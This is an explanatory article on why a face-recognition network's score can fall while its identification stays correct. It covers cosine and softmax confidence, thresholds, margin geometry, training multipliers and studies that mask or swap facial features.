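# Why a face-recognition network's confidence can fall while its identification stays correct

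## How a network identifies a face and what its confidence means

Face-recognition systems identify people from images of their faces. Most current systems use a convolutional network, a program that learns from labelled photographs which visual patterns tell one person from another. The system gives an answer and a score, which people often read as its confidence in that answer. If someone alters a nose, an eyebrow or a few pixels in a photograph, the system may still identify the right person, but with a lower score.

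In *ReliableSwap*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on 1,000 celebrity portraits. They used an editing program to change only one part of each face, then compared each edited portrait with its original using ArcFace, a widely used recognition network. An untouched portrait scores 1.00 against itself. The average score fell to 0.76 with different eyes, 0.90 with a different nose, 0.91 with a different mouth and 0.95 with a different jaw. The team also tested identity retrieval, which is whether a search still finds the right person, but the results differed so little that they left out the figures. These results are averages, so the network may still have got some individual portraits wrong.

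What a score of 0.76 means depends on how the network arrives at it.

### From photograph to embedding

Computers have compared faces since the 1960s, at first using distances between features that an operator marked by hand. *Deep Face Recognition* (Wang and Deng, 2018) dates the shift to deep networks to 2014, when a system named DeepFace scored 97.35 percent on a standard test and people scored 97.53 percent. Within three years, the best networks had passed 99.80 percent.

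Other software prepares the photograph before the network processes it. A detector finds the face, and a second program locates landmarks on it. The software then aligns the face by shifting and scaling the image so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026), a test built from public videos of Brazilian politicians, used aligned crops of 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 numbers per face in colour.

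The network passes the image's pixel values through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer holds many filters, each a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three. Each filter slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Pooling layers then shrink the picture by keeping the largest value in each two-by-two block. The network described in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* starts from 224 by 224 pixels and pools five times, which leaves a seven-by-seven grid. Each cell of that grid depends on a large part of the face.

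A face-recognition network learns its filters through training, which adjusts the weights over millions of photographs until the network can tell apart the people in them. In VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, the early layers respond to edges, textures and local detail, while later ones carry information about gender, age and identity, according to *Prediction error processing and sharpening of expected information across the face-processing hierarchy*.

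Near the end of its stack of layers, the network turns the face into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the network that Diano and colleagues tested, the list has 512 entries. No single entry has to represent a particular feature, such as the nose or an eyebrow. A change to one eyebrow alters the filter responses around it, and by the last layers it can shift all 512 numbers a little.

Wang and Deng point out that two photographs of the same person can differ more than photographs of two different people. Many networks therefore train with a rule that increases the angle between different people's embeddings. ArcFace is one of these networks, and its users also compare embeddings by angle.

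### Three tasks, and what counts as correct

In the simplest task, the network chooses among the people it was trained on. It ends in one output for each person, and its answer is the person with the largest output. The answer is correct if that person is the one in the picture. Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained such a classifier on 17 actors, with 100 images of each, and held back 15 images per actor for testing. Because the classifier has outputs only for those 17 actors, it will pick one of them even when shown a stranger.

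The network used in *Understanding of facial features in face perception* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) outputs 512 numbers, each of which is the score of one person in a list of 512 people. Readers can mistake this output for a 512-number embedding, whose entries don't correspond to particular people.

Most practical systems must handle people who were not in the training photographs. They search a gallery, a store of images of known people, for the best match to a probe, the image to be identified. The network computes an embedding for the probe and for every gallery image, and the system ranks the gallery images by how similar their embeddings are to the probe's. The person in the most similar image is the top-ranked identity. In the Brazilian test, the gallery held 70,861 official portraits of politicians, and the probes were 547,519 face images from videos of 5,103 of them.

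In closed-set identification, the person in the probe is certain to be in the gallery, and the answer is correct when the right person ranks first. In open-set identification, the person may be missing, so the system also needs a threshold, a score below which it declares no match. *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) compares a gallery search to laboratory experiments in which a human subject must pick one of several faces, except that the algorithm needs a threshold to reject weak matches. An open-set answer is correct when the right person ranks first and scores above the threshold, or when the system declares no match for someone who is not in the gallery. A score drop, the fall in the correct person's score after a change to the image, can therefore cause an open-set failure even when the ranking has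 not changed.

In verification, the system compares two images and declares a match if their score reaches the threshold, without ranking any candidates. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner. The system is correct if it accepts two images of one person or rejects images of two different people. Verification survives an edit if the score stays on the correct side of the threshold, even if the score changes.

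All of this assumes that everyone agrees whose face is in the image, and some edits put that in doubt. In *What makes you, you?*, Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022) pasted one person's eyes, nose or mouth onto another person's face. They conceded that assigning an identity to the result is arbitrary, so they counted both possible answers. After a nose swap, VGG-Face named the person who received the nose in 91.64 percent of cases, compared with 96.15 percent for the unaltered photographs, and never named the donor. These percentages are identification rates and do not measure how far the score fell when the network stayed right.

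### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

A classifier with a fixed list of people usually reports a softmax probability. The network first produces a raw score z for each of the C people it knows, and the softmax formula turns the raw scores into shares:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(C))]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a network can identify three people and gives them raw scores of 6, 3 and 1, with the 6 going to the right person. That person's share is 0.95. If an edit raises the second score from 3 to 5 and changes nothing else, the right person's share drops to 0.73, even though their raw score is still 6. A softmax probability depends on the scores of everyone on the list, so it can fall because someone else's score rose.

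Gallery searches and pair checks mostly use cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two lists, so dividing by it leaves a value that depends only on their directions. With embeddings of just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 0.96. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. It depends only on the two embeddings being compared, so enlarging the gallery doesn't change existing cosines. Some systems report the squared distance between embeddings instead. *ScoreShield* (2026) notes that the two measures rank pairs identically when the embeddings have length 1.

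The scores that Yuan and colleagues reported are cosines, so 0.76 corresponds to an angle of roughly 40 degrees, not a 76 percent probability that the identification is correct. Their scores start at 1.00 because the first comparison is between an image and itself. In real use, the probe image is compared with a different photograph of the same person, so the score starts lower.

How low a score can be and still indicate a match depends on the system. In *IDFace* (2025), a study of protecting stored face data, the best thresholds for the networks tested were about 0.15 to 0.25. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, marks 0.6 as a rough reference line and warns that thresholds vary with the implementation, image preparation and acceptable rate of false matches. Reading the score as a percentage chance of being correct can be badly misleading. In the Brazilian videos, 280,008 probes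 had a cosine between 0.30 and 0.60 with the correct portrait, yet the network ranked the right politician first among more than 70,000 candidates for 98.97 percent of them. At 0.30 and below, the rate was 19.10 percent. These figures come from a closed-set search with a single network, so they can't be assumed to hold for other systems.

A softmax probability is one person's share of a total split among everyone the network was trained on. The shares add up to 1 even when the face is a stranger's, and one of them may still be large. A drop of 0.2 in softmax probability is not equivalent to a drop of 0.2 in cosine similarity, because the softmax probability depends on everyone the network was trained on, while cosine similarity depends only on the two images being compared.

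Decision confidence is an estimate of the probability that a match or non-match decision is correct. Researchers may derive it from, for instance, the distance between the similarity score and the threshold. It can be high even when similarity is very low, because a cosine near zero is good evidence that two faces belong to different people. With a threshold of 0.25, a fall in similarity from 0.90 to 0.76 might barely change decision confidence, whereas a fall from 0.40 to 0.27 would bring it close to 50%.

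### What researchers change in the image

Pixel changes alter the image without singling out a facial feature. They include blur, noise, lower contrast and alterations calculated to mislead the network. Richard Webster and colleagues strengthened such changes step by step to find the point at which matching failed. They first removed the people whom the algorithm already confused with others, because those errors would have made the result harder to interpret.

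Occlusion covers part of the face so that the network cannot use it. Zhang and colleagues set the pixels in a rectangle over the eyes, nose, mouth or eyebrows to zero. The rectangle covered 800 pixels, about 6 percent of the image, except over the eyebrows, where it covered 400. For comparison, they placed rectangles of the same sizes at random. They measured the share of faces classified correctly. In *Found in Translation* (2025), Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues removed the same region from both images of a pair and recorded the change in cosine similarity. The method in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) moves a patch across the picture in fixed steps, regardless of facial features, and measures the cosine distance each time.

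A feature edit replaces or reshapes one part of the face and leaves something face-like in its place. *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition* (2024) covers edits such as bushy eyebrows, big noses, big lips, beards and glasses. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024), Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole swapped in another person's eyes or mouth and, in separate images, changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and mouth. Changing these distances alters the face's configuration but leaves its features the same.

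Image edits can change more or less of a face than requested. Ilyosbekov asked five commercial image-editing services to tighten the jaw and neck of synthetic faces, and some of the services also smoothed the forehead or altered the eyes. When the services were given only a written request, the median cosine similarity between the original and edited faces ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 across services. The 0.96 came from FLUX 3, which had barely changed the jaw, so a small drop in score can simply mean that the edit was small.

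A person's appearance also varies between unedited photographs because of ageing, glasses, masks, smiles and lighting. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) separates attributes tied to a person's identity from those that vary between pictures of the same person, such as eyeglasses. Deployed systems have to handle these natural changes, but they are harder to study than edits because an edited photograph can be compared with its original. Two photographs taken ten years apart usually differ in lighting, pose and hairstyle as well as age, so a lower score between them cannot be attributed to ageing alone.

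## Why the identity can stay the same while the score falls

A recognition system picks the person with the highest score, so its answer depends only on the order of the scores. Its confidence depends on how large the scores are or how far apart they are. If an edit brings the right person's score closer to everyone else's but leaves it the highest, the confidence falls and the answer stays the same.

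The score gap is the top-ranked identity's score minus the runner-up's. A correct identification becomes wrong only when this gap closes completely, so the gap measures how far the correct identity's score can fall relative to the runner-up's before the identification changes.

### Softmax probabilities

Take a classifier that knows three people, Anna, Ben and Carla, and show it a photograph of Anna. It gives them raw scores of 8, 5 and 4. Dividing every term of the softmax formula by exp(8) leaves a sum that is easy to check by hand:

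p(Anna) = 1 / [1 + exp(−3) + exp(−4)] = 1 / (1 + 0.050 + 0.018) = 0.94

Now someone edits Anna's eyebrows, and her raw score drops to 6 while the other two stay put:

p(Anna) = 1 / [1 + exp(−1) + exp(−2)] = 1 / (1 + 0.368 + 0.135) = 0.67

Anna's probability has fallen by 27 percentage points but is still the highest. Her raw score would have to fall below 5 before Ben's was higher, and at that point her probability would be 42 percent.

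A person whose softmax probability is above 50 percent must rank first, because everyone else shares less than half. A person below 50 percent may or may not rank first, and the lowest probability that can do so depends on how many people the classifier has to choose from. The leader needs at least a third when there are three people, but 3 percent can be enough when there are 38.

The probability can also stay high when it should fall. Suppose heavy blur lowers all three raw scores by 2, to 6, 3 and 2. The differences between them don't change, so the formula still gives Anna 94 percent. The network has detected less resemblance to Anna, but the softmax probability doesn't reflect this.

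| Raw scores (Anna, Ben, Carla) | Score gap | Softmax probability for Anna | Log of the summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 4 | 3 | 94% | 8.07 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 1 | 67% | 6.41 |
| 6, 3, 2 | 3 | 94% | 6.07 |

The last column does reflect the loss. It is the logarithm of the softmax formula's denominator. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using its negative, which they called "energy", to detect pictures unlike those a classifier was trained on. They tested a classifier trained only on ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its top softmax probability was 0.99 for a picture of a house number and 1.00 for a picture of a kind it was trained on. The logarithm was 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the other picture.

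The team then tested both measures on six sets of unfamiliar pictures, using thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar ones. On average, the softmax probability wrongly accepted 51 percent of the unfamiliar pictures and the energy measure 33 percent, which is still a lot. The tests were not on face recognition, but the arithmetic is the same for any softmax classifier.

### Cosine scores in a gallery search

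In a gallery search, editing the photograph moves the probe's embedding but not the stored embeddings. How far can the probe's embedding move before the search returns a different identity?

Call the probe's embedding p, the correct person's gallery embedding a and the runner-up's b. Give all three a length of 1, so that each cosine is simply a dot product. Let the probe have a cosine of 0.70 with the correct person and 0.30 with the runner-up, and let the two gallery embeddings have a cosine of 0.10 with each other. The two people swap places where p·a equals p·b, which is the same as p·(a − b) = 0. The points that satisfy this equation form a flat boundary halfway between a and b. The shortest distance from p to that boundary is the score gap divided by the distance between the two gallery embeddings:

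‖a − b‖ = √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.10) = √1.8 = 1.342

distance = (p·a − p·b) / ‖a − b‖ = 0.40 / 1.342 = 0.298

The correct person stays ahead of this runner-up as long as an edit moves the probe's embedding by less than 0.298, in any direction. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the general formula, which also covers embeddings of unequal length.

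The correct person's score can fall a long way within that limit. A cosine of 0.70 is an angle of 45.6 degrees, and moving the embedding 0.298 along the unit sphere turns it by about 17 degrees. If it turns directly away from a, the angle grows to 62.7 degrees and the cosine drops to 0.46. The runner-up's cosine is then 0.33, so the correct person still comes first.

Whether the identification stays correct depends on the direction the embedding moves as well as the distance. Suppose it moves straight toward the boundary instead. It reaches the boundary after moving 0.302 (slightly more than 0.298, because it has to follow the curve of the sphere), and at that point both people score 0.52. If it moves any further, the search returns the wrong person. So with the same probe and gallery, the correct person's score can be 0.46 when the answer is right and 0.52 when it is wrong. The size of the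 score drop alone can't show whether the identification is still correct, because that also depends on the runner-up's score.

Most galleries hold many more than two people. The same calculation applies to everyone other than the correct person, and the smallest distance sets the limit. The runner-up does not always have the smallest distance. A third person with a score of only 0.25, whose embedding has a cosine of −0.20 with the correct person's, lies behind a boundary 0.290 away. Voráček and Hein also give a cruder limit that needs only the probe's distances to the two gallery embeddings and equals half their difference. In the example with two people, this limit is 0.204, which is safe but about a third less than the actual distance to the boundary.

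These limits apply to the embedding. They don't directly determine how much an editor can change the pixels, since a network can turn a small change in the picture into a large movement of the embedding. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) connects the two by adding random noise to many copies of an image, 1,000 by default, and averaging the resulting embeddings. The averaging limits how far the embedding can move for a given amount of pixel change. The tests used images of birds and everyday objects, and the guarantee holds only for the averaged embedding, so it doesn't carry over to an ordinary face-recognition network.

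An ordinary network may still leave plenty of room for an embedding to move before the identity changes. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) measured the angles in a standard collection of face photographs, using a network they had trained on about half a million images. On average, a photograph's embedding lay 28 degrees from the centre of that person's embeddings, and that centre lay 67 degrees from the nearest other person's. If the direction in which a photograph deviates from its own centre is unrelated to the direction of the other centre, these averages imply a cosine of 0.88 with the person's own centre and 0.35 with the other. The embedding could then move a distance of 0.48 before the other person became the closer match. There would usually be less room in a search against single photographs, because their embeddings are off-centre too.

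Training is much of the reason the score can fall without the identity changing. ArcFace adds 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a training photograph and the correct person before it calculates the error. To keep the error low, the network has to place each photograph much closer to the correct person than to anyone else. An edit can then move the embedding away from the correct person, lowering the cosine, while that person remains the closest match.

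### When the right person comes first and still fails

Suppose the system in the example has a threshold of 0.60. It declares no match, even though the correct person still ranks first with a score of 0.46. Crossing the threshold also takes a much smaller move than changing the ranking. A move of 0.13 can lower the score from 0.70 to 0.60, while the ranking is certain to stay the same for moves of up to 0.298. With a threshold of 0.25, at the upper end of the range in the IDFace study, a score of 0.46 would pass easily.

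Operators choose between these policies according to who checks the results. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute that tests face-recognition software, contrasts an investigation, in which a person reviews the top candidates whatever their scores, with "lights out" identification, in which the system returns only candidates above a threshold. His example lists eight candidates, with scores starting at 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626 (these are not cosines), and uses a threshold of 3.0. If every score fell by 0.5, the investigator would still see the same eight people in the same order, but the automatic system would return nobody.

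This happens with real photographs too. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often comes back first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human has to decide. Algorithms have since improved, but the problem remains. Grother placed a 2004 self-portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with earlier and later photographs of himself. In 2026, most searches returned the portrait first with a high score, but one of the remaining hard cases returned it first with a weak score.

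Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how much the results of ranking and of a fixed threshold can differ. They searched galleries of up to 12,926 people with police-style portraits, then blurred the probes or reduced their resolution. With a threshold set on good images, the searches ended up recognising fewer than 2 percent of the people who were in the gallery. The team also ran each search through ten separately trained networks and checked whether all ten ranked the same person first. On the worst probes, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the ten agreed for 28 to 46 percent of the people in the gallery, depending on the gallery's make-up. When they agreed, they were right at least 97 percent of the time. Many searches therefore still ranked the right person first after the scores had fallen below the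 threshold. All the portraits were of Black men and the damage was artificial, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that every search ranks somebody first, even when the person searched for isn't in the gallery. The ranking from a single network therefore can't replace the threshold.

### Why some networks stay near 100 percent

In some networks the reverse happens, and the cosine falls a long way while the softmax probability hardly changes. This happens because of a multiplier that the networks' designers added for training.

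During training, ArcFace works as a classifier. It keeps one direction for each person in the training set, calculates the cosine between the photograph's embedding and each direction, and feeds the results into softmax. Raw cosines can't produce a high probability when there are many people, because they only range from −1 to 1 and their exponentials are close together. For one of the training sets in the ArcFace experiments, which had 85,000 people, softmax would give the right person a probability of only 0.003 percent even if the cosine were a perfect 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else.

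Deng and colleagues therefore multiply every cosine by 64 first. They took the value from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, who had worked out a minimum for the multiplier:

s ≥ [(C − 1) / C] × log[(C − 1) × P / (1 − P)]

Here s is the multiplier, C is the number of people, and P is the probability that a photograph should get when it points exactly in its own person's direction. For 85,000 people and a target probability of 99 percent, the formula gives a minimum multiplier of about 16, so 64 is about four times the minimum.

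The gallery example shows the effect if such a classifier has only those two people to choose between. The correct person's cosine starts at 0.70 and the other person's at 0.30. The multiplier turns the gap of 0.40 into 25.6, so the odds in favour of the correct person are exp(25.6) to 1, or more than 100 billion to 1. After the edit, the cosines are 0.46 and 0.33. The gap, 0.126 before rounding, becomes 8.1, and the odds are still about 3,200 to 1. The correct person's cosine has fallen by a third, but the softmax probability has fallen only from practically 100 percent to 99.97 percent. The gap would have to shrink to 0.072 before the probability dropped to 99 percent.

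A smaller multiplier gives a very different result. *AdaCos* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) criticises 64 as too large, because the probability can stay very high even when the angle to the correct person is close to 90 degrees, which leaves training little to correct. Its own rule sets the multiplier at √2 × log(C − 1), which is again about 16 for 85,000 people. If everyone except the two people in the example has a cosine of 0, the same edit with a multiplier of 16 lowers the correct person's probability from 46 percent to 2 percent.

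The correct person ranks first in all of these cases, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. But the same edit to the same photograph lowers the softmax confidence by either 0.03 or 44 percentage points, depending on the multiplier a designer chose for training. Drops in softmax confidence from different networks are therefore hard to compare without knowing the multipliers.

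The multiplier of 64 is still common. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, used it in all 180 networks they trained, across three popular training methods. They also note that the usual practice after training is to discard the classification layer and compare faces by the dot product of their embeddings. A search with such a network returns cosines, so the fall from 0.70 to 0.46 is visible in the results.

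### An early test with altered pixels

In *Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks in Facial Recognition Domain*, Alparslan, Alparslan and colleagues (2020) recorded both the network's confidence and its answer, which makes their experiment a useful early demonstration. They retrained a general image-recognition network to tell apart 38 people, using 64 greyscale photographs of each. They kept one evenly lit photograph per person for testing, and the network named all 38 people correctly before any changes.

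For the single-pixel test, they divided each photograph into 56 squares and picked one pixel at random from each. They changed those pixels one at a time, by about half the range from black to white, and ran the classifier after each change. They kept the change that most lowered the confidence in the right person. It lowered confidence by an average of about 15 percent of its original value (16.2 percent in their detailed results), and the classifier still identified everyone correctly. When they changed the two most damaging pixels together, confidence fell by 25.7 percent and the classifier got one person wrong.

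Changes to every pixel did much more harm. The team brightened and darkened neighbouring parts of the picture in a checkerboard pattern, which left the faces recognisable to people. The mildest version cut confidence by 65.9 percent and caused the network to misclassify 44.7 percent of the photographs. The strongest version cut confidence by 84.2 percent and raised misclassification to 81.6 percent, or 31 of the 38 people.

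For one person, the classifier's confidence in the right answer started at 0.625. It fell to 0.444 with two altered pixels and to 0.344 with the mildest checkerboard, but the answer was still correct both times. At 0.344, nearly two-thirds of the probability belonged to other people, but it was spread over 37 of them, and none had a larger share than the correct person. With the heaviest checkerboard, confidence fell to 0.042, and someone else had a higher probability.

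The single-pixel figure comes from the most damaging of 56 attempts on each photograph, so a pixel chosen at random would do less damage. The team acknowledges that a search of all 32,256 pixels might find a more damaging one. The classifier was also small, and zero errors on only 38 test photographs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8 percent. Alparslan and colleagues found no clear pattern in where the most damaging pixels lay on the face.

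## The view that the drop shows which parts of the face the network uses

The most direct explanation for a falling score is that the edit removed something the network was using. If someone covers an eyebrow and leaves every other pixel alone, any change in the score must come from the cover. If that cover lowers the cosine similarity by 0.10, while one of the same size on the cheek lowers it by 0.01, the eyebrow seems to have contributed more to the match.

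The strength of this view is that it rests on a controlled experiment. The researcher covers one region of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. The network gives the same image the same score every time, so there is no noise from tired or distracted subjects. The researcher also doesn't need access to the network's layers or weights. The results could have contradicted the view. If a network drew equally on the whole image, covers of the same size would lower the score by about the same amount wherever they were placed, but in practice the amounts differ a great deal.

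### Importance as a difference between scores

A region's importance is the original score minus the score after the change. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, applied this definition to pairs of photographs. If S(A, B) is the cosine similarity of photographs A and B, and A(n) and B(n) are the same photographs with region n blacked out, the importance of the region is

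Δ(n) = S(A, B) − S(A(n), B(n))

If the score falls from 0.70 to 0.62 without the eyes, the importance of the eyes is 0.08. A negative value means the score rose when the region was removed. This can happen when the region differs between the two photographs, for instance because the person has a moustache in only one.

A big mask usually lowers the score more than a small one, so Doh and colleagues give small regions extra weight. They divide the area of each photograph by the area of its mask, multiply the two results together to get the weight, and then multiply the region's importance by that weight. For example, a cheek that fills 10 percent of both photographs might have an importance of 0.08, and an eyebrow that fills 5 percent might have an importance of 0.03. The cheek ranks first by raw importance and also by importance per percent of the image, at 0.008 to 0.006. But the cheek's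 weight is 100 and the eyebrow's is 400, so the eyebrow ranks first after weighting, at 12 to 8. The order of the features can therefore depend on how researchers correct for size, and many make no correction.

The colour of the mask mattered much less. In the team's examples, black masks and white masks gave nearly the same results, and random noise gave slightly different ones.

The team also pasted patches from one photograph into the other and found that the importance of some untouched regions changed. They suggest this happened because the patches didn't line up exactly with the regions and because networks combine information from the whole face. If the second reason is right, a region's importance holds only for a particular pair of photographs, and only while the rest of the face stays the same.

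Importance rankings have some predictive value. In their 2025 follow-up, Doh and colleagues ranked regions with three explanation methods, then covered the regions one after another in 350 pairs of photographs, starting with the most important. If a ranking is good, the score should change quickly at first and slowly later. All three methods beat a random order at some stage of the test. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's responses to many partly covered images, performed best.

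### Swapping eyes, noses and mouths

Ferrari and colleagues swapped parts between faces and found large differences between regions. They used four photographs each of 25 men and 25 women from the collection used to train VGG-Face. To move a feature from one face to another, they fitted a three-dimensional face model to both photographs, cut the feature into small triangles, stretched each triangle to fit the new face and blended the edges into the surrounding skin. The new face kept its own hair, head outline and background.

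They first pasted features between photographs of the same person, which shows how much the pasting itself lowers accuracy. VGG-Face named the right person in 96.42 percent of the unaltered photographs, 94.54 percent after an eye swap, 94.67 percent after a mouth swap and 92.72 percent after a nose swap. The team attributes the lower figure for the nose to the way it sticks out from the face, which makes its appearance change more with the angle of the head.

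Next they swapped features between different people and counted how often VGG-Face still identified the face as the recipient's. They repeated the test with three other networks, this time as a search through a gallery containing one photograph of each of the 50 people.

| Network | Unaltered | Eyes and eyebrows swapped | Nose swapped | Mouth swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face (chooses among 2,622 people) | 96.15% | 32.92% | 91.64% | 92.45% |
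| InceptionV1 (searches a gallery of 50) | 90.2% | 60.9% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 (searches a gallery of 50) | 88.7% | 60.9% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| SENet (searches a gallery of 50) | 85.4% | 63.4% | 75.6% | 78.5% |

Swapping the eyes and eyebrows reduced identification the most in all four networks. In VGG-Face it lowered the identification rate by 63 percentage points, compared with 2 points for pasting in the same person's own eyes. Swapping the nose lowered the rate by only 4.5 points, and 3.7 of those could come from the pasting. The effect of pasting can't explain such a large gap between the eyes and the nose, though whether such edits are fair tests of a feature is a separate question.

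The size of the gap depends on the network, though. Swapping the eyes lowered VGG-Face's confidence 14 times as much as swapping the nose, but it lowered SENet's only about twice as much (22 points against 10). This may be partly because VGG-Face had 2,622 people to choose from, so an altered face had many more chances to resemble someone else.

The networks rarely took the recipient for the donor. After an eye swap, VGG-Face named the donor in 1.12 percent of cases and a third person about two-thirds of the time. In the gallery searches, the donor came first in 12 to 27 percent of cases. The eye region was therefore often necessary for a correct identification, but it was seldom enough to identify the donor when the rest of the face was someone else's.

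The averages also don't show that the effect depended on whether the donor and recipient were of the same sex. When they were, a nose swap lowered VGG-Face's identification rate from 99.2 to 86.6 percent. When they were of opposite sexes, the rate after a nose swap was 97.3 percent, slightly above the 94.4 percent for unaltered photographs. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that two people of the same sex tend to have similar hair and surroundings, so the network depends more on the features inside the face.

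The gallery searches ranked candidates by cosine similarity, but the team reported only the top-ranked candidate. Other studies report similarity scores, though for different networks and edits. In the portraits that Yuan and colleagues edited, new eyes lowered the average cosine similarity much more than a new nose or mouth. Santos, Santiago and Marques (2026), in *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models*, covered features of celebrity portraits with rectangles and compared each portrait with its original. Covering the eyes lowered the similarity most, followed by the nose and then the mouth. They had enlarged the eye rectangle to allow for turned heads, so the larger mask may explain part of the eyes' greater effect.

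### Separating the eyebrows from the eyes

Ferrari and colleagues treated the eyes and eyebrows as one region, so their results can't show which of the two matters more. Zhang and colleagues masked them separately. They assembled three datasets, each with 512 people and about 52,000 photographs. For each dataset they trained a network on 36,400 intact photographs and tested it on the other 15,600.

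On average, the networks identified the person correctly in 86.5 percent of the intact test photographs. Masking the eyebrows lowered accuracy by 43.0 percentage points, to 43.5 percent. Masking the eyes lowered it by 30.1 points, the mouth by 20.3 and the nose by 14.5, while masks of the same sizes at random positions lowered it by about 6. The eyebrow mask had the largest effect even though it was half as large as the others.

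The order was the same in all three datasets, although the eyebrows' lead over the eyes ranged from 6.6 to 16.9 points. It also held for two other network designs and for networks trained with the CosFace and ArcFace rules. To check whether facial expressions explained the result, the team ran the test separately on photographs of each expression, and the eyebrows still mattered most.

The main networks were weak by current standards. They scored between 94 and 96 percent on the standard test of face pairs, where the best systems score above 99.80 percent. A stronger network might make better use of the features that remain, so its losses may not be the same size.

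Zhang and colleagues also blurred each feature at four levels, using Gaussian blur with sigmas of 2, 8, 10 and 20 pixels. Gaussian blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and sigma sets how far the averaging reaches. Accuracy fell gradually for every feature, but at all four levels blurring the eyebrows lowered it less than blurring the eyes, mouth or nose. Losing the eyebrows lowered accuracy the most only when the team replaced the features with black.

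Heavy blur removes the hairs and edges of an eyebrow but leaves a dark smudge in the right place. The network may therefore need to detect an eyebrow's presence and position more than its detailed appearance. The team suggests that the eyebrows' position may help the network analyse the rest of the face. If so, an eyebrow can be important without doing much to distinguish one person from another. The sudden loss could also come partly from the black rectangle, which is unlike anything in the training photographs.

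Covering a feature with a single mask can show that a network depends on it, but not whether the network depends on its shape, its texture or just its presence as a landmark. The blurring test helps to separate these possibilities.

### Why the importances don't add up

The accuracy lost when a region is masked does not measure that region's share of the result, because the losses can add up to more than the whole. In the eyebrow-masking study, the losses from masking four features one at a time add up to 107.9 percentage points, but the networks' accuracy was only 86.5 percent to begin with. When Zhang and colleagues masked all four features at once, accuracy fell by 77.8 points, to just under 9 percent. That is still about 45 times the rate from guessing among 512 people, so the networks also used other parts of the image, such as the skin, hair or outline of the face.

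The team masked the features in pairs as well:

| Masked pair | Loss when masked together (points) | Sum of the separate losses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows and mouth | 68.9 | 63.3 |
| Eyes and mouth | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| Eyebrows and nose | 60.5 | 57.5 |
| Eyebrows and eyes | 54.5 | 73.1 |
| Eyes and nose | 45.2 | 44.6 |
| Mouth and nose | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Masking the eyes and mouth together lowered confidence by 12.6 points more than the sum of the drops from masking each alone. Zhang and colleagues take such results as evidence that the network processes the face as a whole. They argue that because the final layer is linear, the effects of masking independent features should add up.

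That argument applies to the raw scores, not to accuracy. Suppose the right person leads the runner-up by 0.40, and masking either the eyes or the mouth narrows the gap by 0.25. Either mask alone leaves the right person first, but both together narrow the gap by 0.50, so the wrong person ranks first. The effects on the score add up exactly, yet accuracy falls only when both features are masked. The excess for the eyes and mouth therefore doesn't show that the network combines the two, and the team would need the raw scores to show that.

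The eyebrows and eyes were the clear exception, with a joint loss far smaller than the sum of their separate losses. Of the errors with masked eyes, 79.1 percent were also errors with masked eyebrows. A photograph that fails under each mask separately counts twice in the sum but only once in the joint loss. The overlap also means that many identifications needed both features, so it makes little sense to divide the result between them.

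### Attribution maps

A researcher who uses masks must decide in advance where one feature ends and the next begins. An attribution map avoids this by assigning a value to every position in the image. Most of these maps rely on gradients, which measure how much a score would change if a pixel or a filter's output changed very slightly.

Zhang and colleagues made maps with Grad-CAM, a common method that uses gradients to weight the filter responses in a network's last convolutional layer. On a scale from 0 to 255, the eyebrows averaged 60 to 64 and the other three features 68 to 75. The eyebrows had the lowest values even though masking them did the most damage.

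The team looked for an explanation in maps of the masked photographs. Covering the eyes, mouth or nose lowered the map's values there by about 10 to 18 points, and other regions gained in relative terms. Covering the eyebrows hardly changed the values. The team proposes that the network can compensate for losing the other features but not the eyebrows, but calls this interpretation speculative.

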